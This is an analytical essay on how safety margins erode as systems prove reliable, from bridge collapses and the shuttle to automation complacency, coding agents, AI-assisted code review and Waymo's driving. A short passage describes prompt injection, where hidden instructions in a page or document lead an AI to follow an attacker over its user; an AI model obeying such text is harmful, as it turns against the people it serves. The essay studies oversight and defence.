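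In 1977, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker found a similar pattern in bridges, which the engineer Henry Petroski later discussed in *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004). Sibly had examined four types of large metal bridge that collapsed after engineers extended existing designs to new situations. In each case, an effect that earlier designers could safely neglect became decisive. For example, wind had little effect on the heavy decks of older suspension bridges. Engineers gradually made the decks lighter and more slender, and in 1940 a moderate wind twisted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge until it fell.

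Sibly and Walker also noticed that such collapses came about 30 years apart. According to Discover, Petroski attributes this interval to the time it takes for a new generation of engineers to emerge and ignore the old lessons. Steel box girders may be an exception to this slow pace. Firth writes in *Learning from history* that they developed rapidly in the 1960s, before two box-girder bridges collapsed during construction in 1970. The collapse of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne killed 35 people, and the collapse of the Cleddau Bridge in Wales killed four.

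The evidence for a 30-year cycle is very weak. The collapses usually cited, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970, give only four intervals, and the researchers chose those collapses knowing when they had happened. Brady asks in *The 30-year failure cycle* whether the pattern could be a coincidence. Petroski made a prediction that could help test it. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, he expected a major cable-stayed bridge to fail catastrophically around 2000.

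In 2004 Petroski instead counted footbridges as the latest example. The best known, London's Millennium Bridge, swayed under its first crowds in 2000 but didn't fall. Discover suggested that a collapse in 2007 might be the predicted failure, seven years late. If a failure still counts when it comes up to seven years early or late, about half of all years will fit the cycle.

Most bridges fail for more ordinary reasons. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes an American database in which 1993 had almost twice as many failures as any other year, because the Mississippi and Missouri rivers flooded. Sibly and Walker were concerned only with new kinds of large bridge, so this doesn't refute them. Their account of how a design fails is much more convincing than the cycle, because engineers can check it by calculating which neglected forces grow as a design gets bigger.

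### Three theories of drift

The law of stretched systems holds that people use every improvement to get more out of a system. It is closely associated with the safety researcher David Woods, and Cook and Rasmussen quoted it in their work on hospitals. If the law is right, margins can shrink without anybody misjudging the risk. The managers Starbuck and Milliken describe trim margins because success has changed their beliefs, but a manager could also push an improved system harder while knowing how dangerous it was. NASA did both. It had promoted the shuttle to Congress as a kind of bus that would pay its way, and it sped up the launch schedule after declaring the shuttle operational. The law is too strong, though, because it implies that nobody ever keeps an improvement as margin.

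Scott Snook's theory of practical drift concerns the gap between written rules and daily work. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Each unit had adapted the rules to suit its own work, which caused no trouble while the units rarely depended on one another. When they suddenly had to coordinate, each assumed that the others were still following the original rules. Snook also explains why a long quiet period can be misleading. The units had succeeded separately, but their ability to work together had almost never been tested.

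Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extends the argument to the organisations meant to prevent drift. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 with 88 people on board after a worn screw mechanism in the tail failed. Over the years, the airline had lengthened the interval between lubrications from a few hundred flight hours to about 2,550. Each change went through an approval process and was modest compared with the previous interval. Dekker argues that regulators and safety staff can contribute to drift by approving small steps from the current baseline without asking how far it has moved from the original one. The warning is useful, but the theory is as easy to fit to any accident as Rasmussen's model is.

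### Organisations that kept their margins

From the 1980s, a group of researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power as examples of organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. They found that staff trained constantly, looked for small errors before they could grow, and let whoever knew most about a problem deal with it, regardless of rank.

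The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on this research and compared NASA with two American naval programmes, one for nuclear reactors and one, called SUBSAFE, for keeping submarines from flooding. The Navy started SUBSAFE two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, and limited how deep each submarine could go until independent inspectors had recertified it. The investigators found several other differences from NASA:

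- Managers responsible for cost and schedule couldn't waive a safety requirement by themselves. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled both.
- The reactor programme recorded the reason for every technical requirement, which makes it harder to drop one just because nobody remembers what it is for.
- Its leaders asked for dissenting opinions, and if there were none, management had to examine the question more thoroughly itself.
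- It had trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of Challenger. NASA didn't use its own accidents to train new engineers.

Organisations can also examine their successes. Meier (2015), writing for test pilots, recommends analysing successful flights as rigorously as failed ones, to find bad decisions that turned out well by luck. He began thinking about this after a hang-gliding accident in circumstances where hundreds of earlier landings had succeeded.

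By 2003, the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This is far stronger evidence of safety than 24 shuttle flights. After a long series of trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, or about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years here. But a fleet of 100 reactors would reach 1,800 reactor-years in 18 years, so even this record can't prove that an accident is very unlikely in the next few decades.

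Critics doubt that research on high-reliability organisations shows what prevents accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex systems with little slack will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that backups can make this worse by adding complexity. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's view against the high-reliability view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear weapons, and found a series of close calls despite their excellent safety record. Leveson and colleagues object that high-reliability researchers often treat reliability as if it were safety.

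The researchers also picked organisations because they had done well, so they don't know how many others had the same practices and still had accidents. An organisation's own account of its practices can't fill that gap. NASA assured the Columbia investigators, before they looked closely, that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem.

The naval programmes are also hard to use as evidence against drift, because the investigators describe SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure, and Rasmussen's model predicts little drift without pressure. SUBSAFE's success shows that an organisation can keep its safety margin when somebody protects it from having to save money, but a company that competes on price may not have that protection.

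Airlines are a better test, because they have competed hard on price for decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Passenger numbers grew more than tenfold over roughly the same period, but the risk per boarding fell by more, a factor of 39. Airlines may still have drifted toward the limit in particular places, as Alaska Airlines did with its lubrication, while better aircraft and training moved the limit outward faster. But half a century of improving safety is evidence against the claim that success always leads to disaster.

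One advantage the airlines had over NASA was more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in ten million ends in a fatal crash, the airlines would need about 30 million flights in a row without a fatal crash. The world's airlines now make about that many flights in a year, whereas the shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

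## Do people check an automated system less once it proves reliable?

Somebody supervising an automated system can start to rely on it within half an hour, whereas an airline needs millions of flights to show that it is safe. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that this reliance makes people worse at catching the system's failures.

Volunteers flew a simple flight simulation. They kept the aircraft on target with a joystick and managed its fuel, while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and dealt with any fault it detected. The system missed some faults, and the volunteers had to catch those themselves. For some volunteers, the system detected the same share of faults throughout, while for others it alternated between good and poor performance every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system caught about a third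 of the faults it missed, compared with about four fifths for people whose system varied.

The researchers attributed this to complacency, which in this field means watching an automated system too little to catch its failures. But when people's only job was to watch the gauges, they were very good at catching failures, however reliable the system was. The volunteers in the first experiment had two other jobs, and it makes some sense to give less attention to a job that the automation usually does correctly. The term "complacency", like "risk compensation", implies an explanation for the behavior it describes.

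With detection rates like these, a less reliable system can leave fewer faults unnoticed. Suppose one system catches 88 of every 100 faults and its operator catches a third of the other 12, so 8 go unnoticed. A second system catches only 75, but its operator stays alert and catches four fifths of the other 25, so 5 go unnoticed.

The experiment doesn't show that this happens in practice, because it compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability, rather than more reliable automation with less reliable automation. It also packed many failures into a short time. An operator whose system fails once a year gets much less practice at spotting failures than the participants did, and has much more reason to think checking is a waste of time.

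### Hands off the wheel

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) had ten people drive a Volvo for four weeks and recorded what they did as they got used to its automation. The car had adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a set distance from the car in front, and Pilot Assist, which also steers to keep the car in its lane. Drivers using Pilot Assist are still responsible and must be ready to take over at any time.

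*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2020) describes a study the institute ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At first, drivers were about as attentive with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, as without it. After a month, according to the corrected figures, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, which leaves the steering to the driver, people were no more distracted than when they drove unaided.

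*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to 29 drivers in three groups. Its figures help put the seventeenfold increase in proportion. In every group, drivers had both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of their total highway driving time, which included driving with and without automation. They spent between 12% and 23% of that time handling phones, dashboard controls, food and other objects.

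The first two groups became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted from the beginning. The second and third groups had a Volvo software update that kept the steering on in places where it used to cut out. The better steering may not explain why the third group was distracted sooner, since the second group behaved more like the first. The researchers had stressed the system's limits to the first two groups and its benefits to the third, which may have mattered more. With only nine or ten people in a group, a few easily distracted drivers could also have changed the result.

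Some drivers go faster, as well as checking less, when they use automation. Monfort and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit on highways with adaptive cruise control or lane centring switched on than when they drove unaided. They looked at free-flowing traffic, so the difference is less likely to come from drivers switching the systems on when the road was clear.

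None of these studies estimated how many crashes the changes caused. According to IIHS, field tests suggest that adaptive cruise control may make driving safer, but neither field tests nor insurance claims show a similar benefit from adding lane centring. Drivers may have offset the benefit by paying less attention, or lane centring, which carmakers sell mainly as a convenience, may never have had much safety benefit.

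### Better advice and worse decisions

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, examined directly whether a better system can make the person using it perform worse. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts with a model of a recruiter who must decide whether to interview a candidate. An AI system gives the candidate a score, *s*, between 0 and 1, and suitable candidates tend to score higher. The system's precision is *a*. When *a* is 1, the score is worthless, and as *a* increases, the score approaches a perfect guide. If half of all candidates are suitable, Bayes's theorem gives:

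*Probability that a candidate is suitable = sᵃ⁻¹ ÷ (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)*

The recruiter can follow the score or investigate the candidate. Investigating always leads to the right decision but takes effort, which costs a fraction *C* of the value of a right decision. It is therefore worth investigating only if the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than *C*. A recruiter who reasons this way follows the AI in clear cases and investigates the doubtful ones, and a more precise AI makes more cases look clear. With *C* at 0.1, the model gives these results:

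| Accuracy of the AI alone | Cases the recruiter leaves to the AI | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% |

When the AI improves from 75% to 87.5%, its error rate on the cases the recruiter leaves to it falls from 5% to 2.6%. But the recruiter leaves it three times as many cases, so the total number of wrong decisions rises. If the recruiter had kept leaving it only the clearest fifth of cases, wrong decisions would have fallen to about 0.04% of all cases. The offset share is about 158%, meaning the extra reliance more than cancels the benefit of the better AI.

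This recruiter judges that the effort saved by investigating 41% of the candidates instead of 80% outweighs the extra mistakes, and is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI. An employer who cares more about mistakes than about the recruiter's effort will disagree. The danger is greatest with a fairly good AI, because a very good one makes so few mistakes that checking hardly matters.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired for an hour at their usual rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew how good each was at mathematics. He randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI systems, and told them how accurate their system was. After 12 practice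 applications, they judged the remaining 32 without feedback. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | Accuracy of the AI alone | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Worse AI | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Almost perfect AI | Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

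These figures are approximate, since they combine the average for recruiters without AI with his estimates of how much each system changed it. They clearly support the claim about effort, because recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But they didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

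The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The difference in accuracy was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (the *p*-value is about 0.5). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point measure that gave recruiters more credit for being confident when they were right. On that measure, recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

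Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the experiment. Recruiters with the better AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. When they overruled it, they must have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. Collins thinks it would be better to remove the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this than to make them more attentive.

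Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well", with other small differences in wording, so nobody can tell whether recruiters were reacting to the adjectives or the percentages. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

His criticism exposes a problem with applying the model to this experiment. In the model, a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but the real recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, less often than either AI. Dell'Acqua says that the tension between precision and effort would remain if effort were imperfect. That is true, but when people stop checking, a firm loses little if their checks were hardly better than guesses and a lot if they had information the AI lacked. In the experiment, the benefit of the worse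 AI came mostly from more experienced recruiters, who were perhaps more likely to have such information.

### Letting a coding agent run

AI agents carry out work themselves, while the recruiters' AI could only give advice, so an agent's mistake can do damage before anyone looks at it. Harvard Business School's AI Institute has revisited Dell'Acqua's experiment to ask whether people will still be attentive enough to oversee agents.

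Some of the best data on this come from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. By default, users must approve each action the agent takes, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in over 40%.

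Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the point where the agent stops.

Anthropic also studied its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

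People outside Anthropic also build agents on its models. A person was involved in 87% of these agents' individual actions on very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the data and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic's figures show a change in how people supervise agents, but it isn't clear that reliability caused it. The longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The length rose smoothly rather than jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that people weren't reacting only to better models. It fell somewhat after mid-January. A typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

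Experienced users may also differ from new ones in more than experience. The accounts in the study were all less than about five months old, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged roughly five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been keener on automation from the start. Users have to approve every action by default, so some of the increase probably comes from people discovering the setting that turns approval off.

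### Less checking or better checking?

Anthropic's figures could show another case of complacency, in which users no longer look before the agent acts because they have seen it get hundreds of things right. Anthropic prefers a more favourable reading, in which experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, and interrupt more because they know what to look for. On this view, people can oversee an agent effectively without approving everything it does, provided they can intervene when it matters.

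The increase in interruptions is evidence against the idea that experienced users have stopped paying attention. But the increase is four percentage points, which also supports The Decoder's conclusion from the same study that these users "don't intervene much more often".

People also often interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases. In others, the agent was slow or doing too much, or the user already had enough help. If experienced users have similar reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

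People could interrupt a larger share of turns while checking less of the work. Suppose each turn contains 5 actions for a new user and 20 for an experienced one. A new user who interrupts 5% of turns interrupts once per 100 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% does so less than once per 200.

The figures for Anthropic's own staff are just as hard to interpret. Interventions fell by 39%, which would be harmless if there were at least 39% fewer mistakes to correct. Success on the hardest tasks doubled, but that could mean a rise from 10% to 20%, which would cut failures by only a ninth, or from 40% to 80%, which would cut them by two thirds. The average number of interventions also covers other tasks, so the two figures may describe different work.

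Unlike approval, watching works only if the user can stop the agent before it does damage or undo the damage afterwards. Software suits this approach because people can test code before they release it, but Anthropic warns that oversight may develop differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. It estimates that 0.8% of the actions of agents built on its models are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 500 actions would include about four that nobody can undo.

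In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people were good at catching failures when they had nothing else to do. But somebody who lets an agent run for 45 minutes will probably use the time for other work, and so may miss more of its failures. A later Anthropic analysis of sessions up to April 2026 found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Few people could watch a screen closely for that long.

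What we most need to know is the share of harmful actions that people stop in time. Researchers could measure it by planting mistakes. With users' consent, they could have an agent occasionally attempt something plainly wrong in a protected copy of the user's files, and record whether anyone noticed. Suppose people who approve every action stop 40% of these attempts. If people who watch stop 60%, watching is the better way to check, and if they stop 10%, it is much worse. Several other details would matter:

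- Researchers should assign people to approve or watch at random, because experienced users may be better at spotting mistakes whichever they do.
- They should count irreversible actions separately, since stopping one a minute late is no use.
- They should follow the same users before and after a model improves. If people stop a smaller share of planted mistakes after the upgrade, that would be good evidence that greater reliability leads to less effective checking.
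- They should also record real harm, both per task and in total.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, thinks companies are already relaxing their checks on AI for a bad reason. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read. The system may then follow those instructions instead of the user's. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the central passage of Rehberger's essay, which applies Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster to AI.

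Rehberger argues that language models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies increasingly let their output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so companies become less careful or stop having people review the output. In his words, "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison, a software developer, had long worried about the same thing and wondered whether anybody would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm that made headlines.

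A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety from attackers than it was of the space shuttle's safety, because an attacker can choose when to change the conditions. Hardly anyone will bother to attack an agent that can only read a calendar, so a year without an attack is very little evidence of what will happen once the agent can make payments.

Rehberger's passage describes a general tendency and gives no figures for how much review companies have dropped or how often that review would have stopped an attack. Defenders of the move away from approval can reply that checking every step never worked very well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval requests, and that people get tired of clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. If so, a company that abandons these checks gives up less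 protection than it seems to.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. If 93% of the agent's proposed actions were fine, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of them. We would need to know whether the 7% that users refused were the dangerous ones, and how many dangerous actions they approved. Anthropic says that its automatic alternative to approval shouldn't replace careful human review where a mistake could damage important systems.

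Rehberger and his critics could both be right. If people were approving almost everything without reading it, dropping the approvals made little difference to safety. But in that case the approvals can't be why so little had gone wrong. Either the agents rarely made dangerous mistakes or few people tried to attack them, and a company can't tell from its clean record which of these it has been relying on.

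## Is AI being run faster as it improves, and do failures follow?

Software companies keep a dated record of every change to their code, including changes that undo earlier ones. This makes programming the best place to check whether people speed up as AI improves, and whether more goes wrong when they do.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version.

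The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

More people were also writing code, so the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the old level. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

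| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through with no human review rose about ninefold. Whether this reduced the company's safety margin depends on how many mistakes the AI reviewers catch compared with the people they replaced, which the researchers didn't measure.

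Review also got slower. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, though they didn't go through more rounds of revision. Among merged pull requests that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 at its peak and about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved in 2026 because more changes skipped this kind of review.

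He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change also fell slightly.

Even so, by the harm formula, total failures double if the number of changes doubles and failures per change stay flat. At this company, a flat revert rate would mean about 3.1 times as many reverts. The estimated increases for individual developers are smaller, at 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. At the old level of output, that would have cut each developer's reverts to about 0.8 times the original number. They rose to 1.4 times instead, an offset share of roughly 300%.

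That percentage looks alarming mainly because the gain was so small. Reverting a change is often an easy repair, and developers also produced about twice as many new features. The bigger problem is that counting reverts misses outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but the researchers can't tell whether these fixed old or new mistakes. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

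He and colleagues describe their results as an upper envelope rather than an industry average because the company was an unusually good place to use AI. It was young, did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. In code begun since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older code. The upper limit applies only to the gain in output, because a company with old, poorly tested software might gain less speed but have more failures.

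### Do faster teams break more?

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software professionals about how quickly their organisations deliver software and how often it fails. According to TechTarget, the 2024 survey of 3,000 people linked every 25% increase in AI adoption to a 1.5% drop in delivery speed and a 7.2% drop in stability. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute* reports that in the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability. DORA changed its scale between the surveys, so we can't tell whether the loss of stability grew or shrank.

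One of DORA's measures of stability is the change failure rate, which RedMonk (2025) defines as failed deployments compared with total deployments. A deployment puts a new version of the software into use. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) notes that the model in DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI has this rate rising from 5% to 6%. A team that also went from 1,000 deployments to 2,000 would have 120 failures instead of 50, or 2.4 times as many. The 6% is a figure in a financial model, not a measurement of real failures.

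According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), the same report treats early instability as a normal stage that organisations pass through while people learn the tools and testing and approval catch up with the volume of code. If that is right, failures should fall again within a few years. Under Rasmussen's model, companies would instead use any new testing capacity to go faster still.

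Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports a far worse result in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. In the company's own 2026 data, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. Together, these would mean four times as many incidents per developer. But 7ynk3r, who quotes the same rise in incidents per pull request, says that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. All three figures could describe the same teams only if those teams had lost about 60% of their developers. More likely, the figures average over different teams or in different ways. A few teams that started with almost no incidents could have produced most of the 242.7% rise, so it would be unwise to rely on that figure.

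Many teams have barely sped up. CircleCI (2026), whose service automatically builds and tests software, looked at 28 million of these runs from September 2025. Average daily runs had grown by 59% in a year, but the median team's had grown by only 4%. The fastest 5% of teams had nearly doubled theirs. A summary of Powell, in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, adds that code written by AI failed more often and took longer to fix. Many of these failures happen in tests, before the software reaches anyone, so some of them show that the checks are working.

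Writing more code also doesn't mean people use more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, with Microsoft's data on which AI tools they used. Developers who adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (individual saved changes) but only 30% more releases. The researchers think releases grew less because people still do some stages themselves, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

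This limits the harm as well as the benefit, because commits that never reach users can't harm them. But each release now contains more than twice as many commits as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). If each commit were still as likely to introduce a fault, the number of faults per release would also more than double. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so they can't say whether that happened.

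Evidence from public code is mixed on whether people review AI's work less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that a person made with AI closed without an explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones, although developers merged them faster.

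### Outages at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report, says that the company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". According to the report, Treadwell, an Amazon executive, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note described safeguards for new uses of generative AI as "not yet fully established".

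Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company says the one AI-related incident involved an engineer following inaccurate advice inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its systems for letting one team's error have too broad an effect.

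If an AI tool drew the advice from the wiki, as Amazon's account seems to imply, then "unrelated to AI" understates AI's role. The incident closely resembles the earlier example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. But Amazon is right that the damage also depends on how far an error can spread, which affects the loss per failure in the harm formula.

Amazon tightened its controls with a 90-day "code safety reset". This is a documented case of a company adding checks after outages, although the company and its own briefing note give different impressions of AI's part in those outages. It is much weaker evidence that faster AI-assisted work causes outages, because Amazon hasn't published how many changes it made, or how many of them failed, before and after its engineers started using the tools.

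Spotify reviewed its controls because of the volume of code changes itself. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company changed its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back software.

### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. By June 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed its cars driving more like humans. SFist (2025) described cars that began to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Later that year, electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reported that the cars hesitated less, passed obstacles more closely and overtook more quickly. It also mentioned illegal U-turns and cars that slowed at stop signs without stopping completely.

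Waymo confirmed that it had changed the programming. Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at the company, told The Wall Street Journal that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (*Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). He said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive.

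Waymo was also sending its cars to more places. In August 2023 it announced a new stage of its San Francisco service, in March 2024 a plan to expand in four cities, and in November 2024 the opening of its Los Angeles service to everyone. A complaint that the law firm Altshuler Berzon (2026) filed with California's utilities regulator lists these announcements as exhibits.

Some of Waymo's earlier caution was useless. Human Progress quotes the Journal's account of a passenger who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown and was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. Waiting there protected nobody, and a stopped car can tempt drivers behind it to overtake dangerously. Hesitation can also be dangerous if it surprises other drivers, much as cars with anti-lock brakes were more likely to be hit from behind on wet roads.

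Rolling through a stop sign is different, because a full stop gives the car time to detect someone it has missed. The same goes for setting off before a pedestrian has reached the kerb, since the pedestrian may stumble or turn back. Passing closer to obstacles is harder to judge. If the new software is better at predicting what a parked car or cyclist will do, the car may need less room for the same level of safety. Waymo would then have used some of the software's reliability to save time, leaving a smaller physical margin even if the risk hasn't changed. The update probably removed a hazard in some situations and reduced the safety margin in others.

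Waymo's overall safety record can't show whether accidents became more frequent after the change in driving style, because it combines miles from before and after. According to SlashGear's *Waymo's Self-Driving Taxis Seemingly Go Off The Rails In San Francisco*, the company claims 91% fewer accidents than human drivers over roughly 100 million miles. If the cars drove the last 20 million of those miles in the new style and had twice as many accidents per mile, the reduction could have fallen from 92.5% to 85% and the combined figure would still be 91%. Detecting such an increase would require Waymo to publish crashes and near misses for each software version on the same streets.

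Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* notes that the robotaxi service has a fairly short history and operates mostly in cities. With so few years of data, a rise in rare, severe crashes could easily go unnoticed.

Meanwhile, American regulators were investigating Waymo cars that had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Schools in Austin reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit, and in December 2025 Waymo announced a voluntary recall to correct the software. Nobody has publicly shown that the new driving style caused the violations. The software may have handled school buses badly all along, and Waymo's cars would have met more of them as the service grew. Either way, driving past a stopped school bus reduces the margin of safety, because the rule exists to protect children whom a driver might not see.

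### Reliability, cost or competition?

People might run AI faster because it fails less often, because it makes work cheaper, or because their rivals and managers push them to. To attribute the faster pace to reliability, we would need to separate the first reason from the other two.

Demirer and colleagues provide some evidence that improvements in AI increase developers' activity. The effects followed the timing of major model launches and were larger for newer kinds of tools. But a new model may also handle longer tasks or work faster, so activity needn't have risen because the model made fewer mistakes. Autonomous agents also do a different job from autocomplete, which could explain their larger effect whatever their error rates.

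He et al. tried to separate the effect of better models from that of experience. They looked for a jump in output after each of three model releases, and then after an invented release in August 2025. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the jumps probably reflected a general upward trend. Output also rose as individual developers used AI more, and had about doubled after nine months. This may be because they learned to use the tools well, or because productive people use them more.

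Lower prices for AI tools can't explain the rise at this company. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, or from under $2 to about $19 per pull request. But each pull request took less of the developer's time. If an hour of that time costs $100, spending $19 on AI pays for itself by saving about 12 minutes. Developers also had no reason to economise, because the company paid for everything they used.

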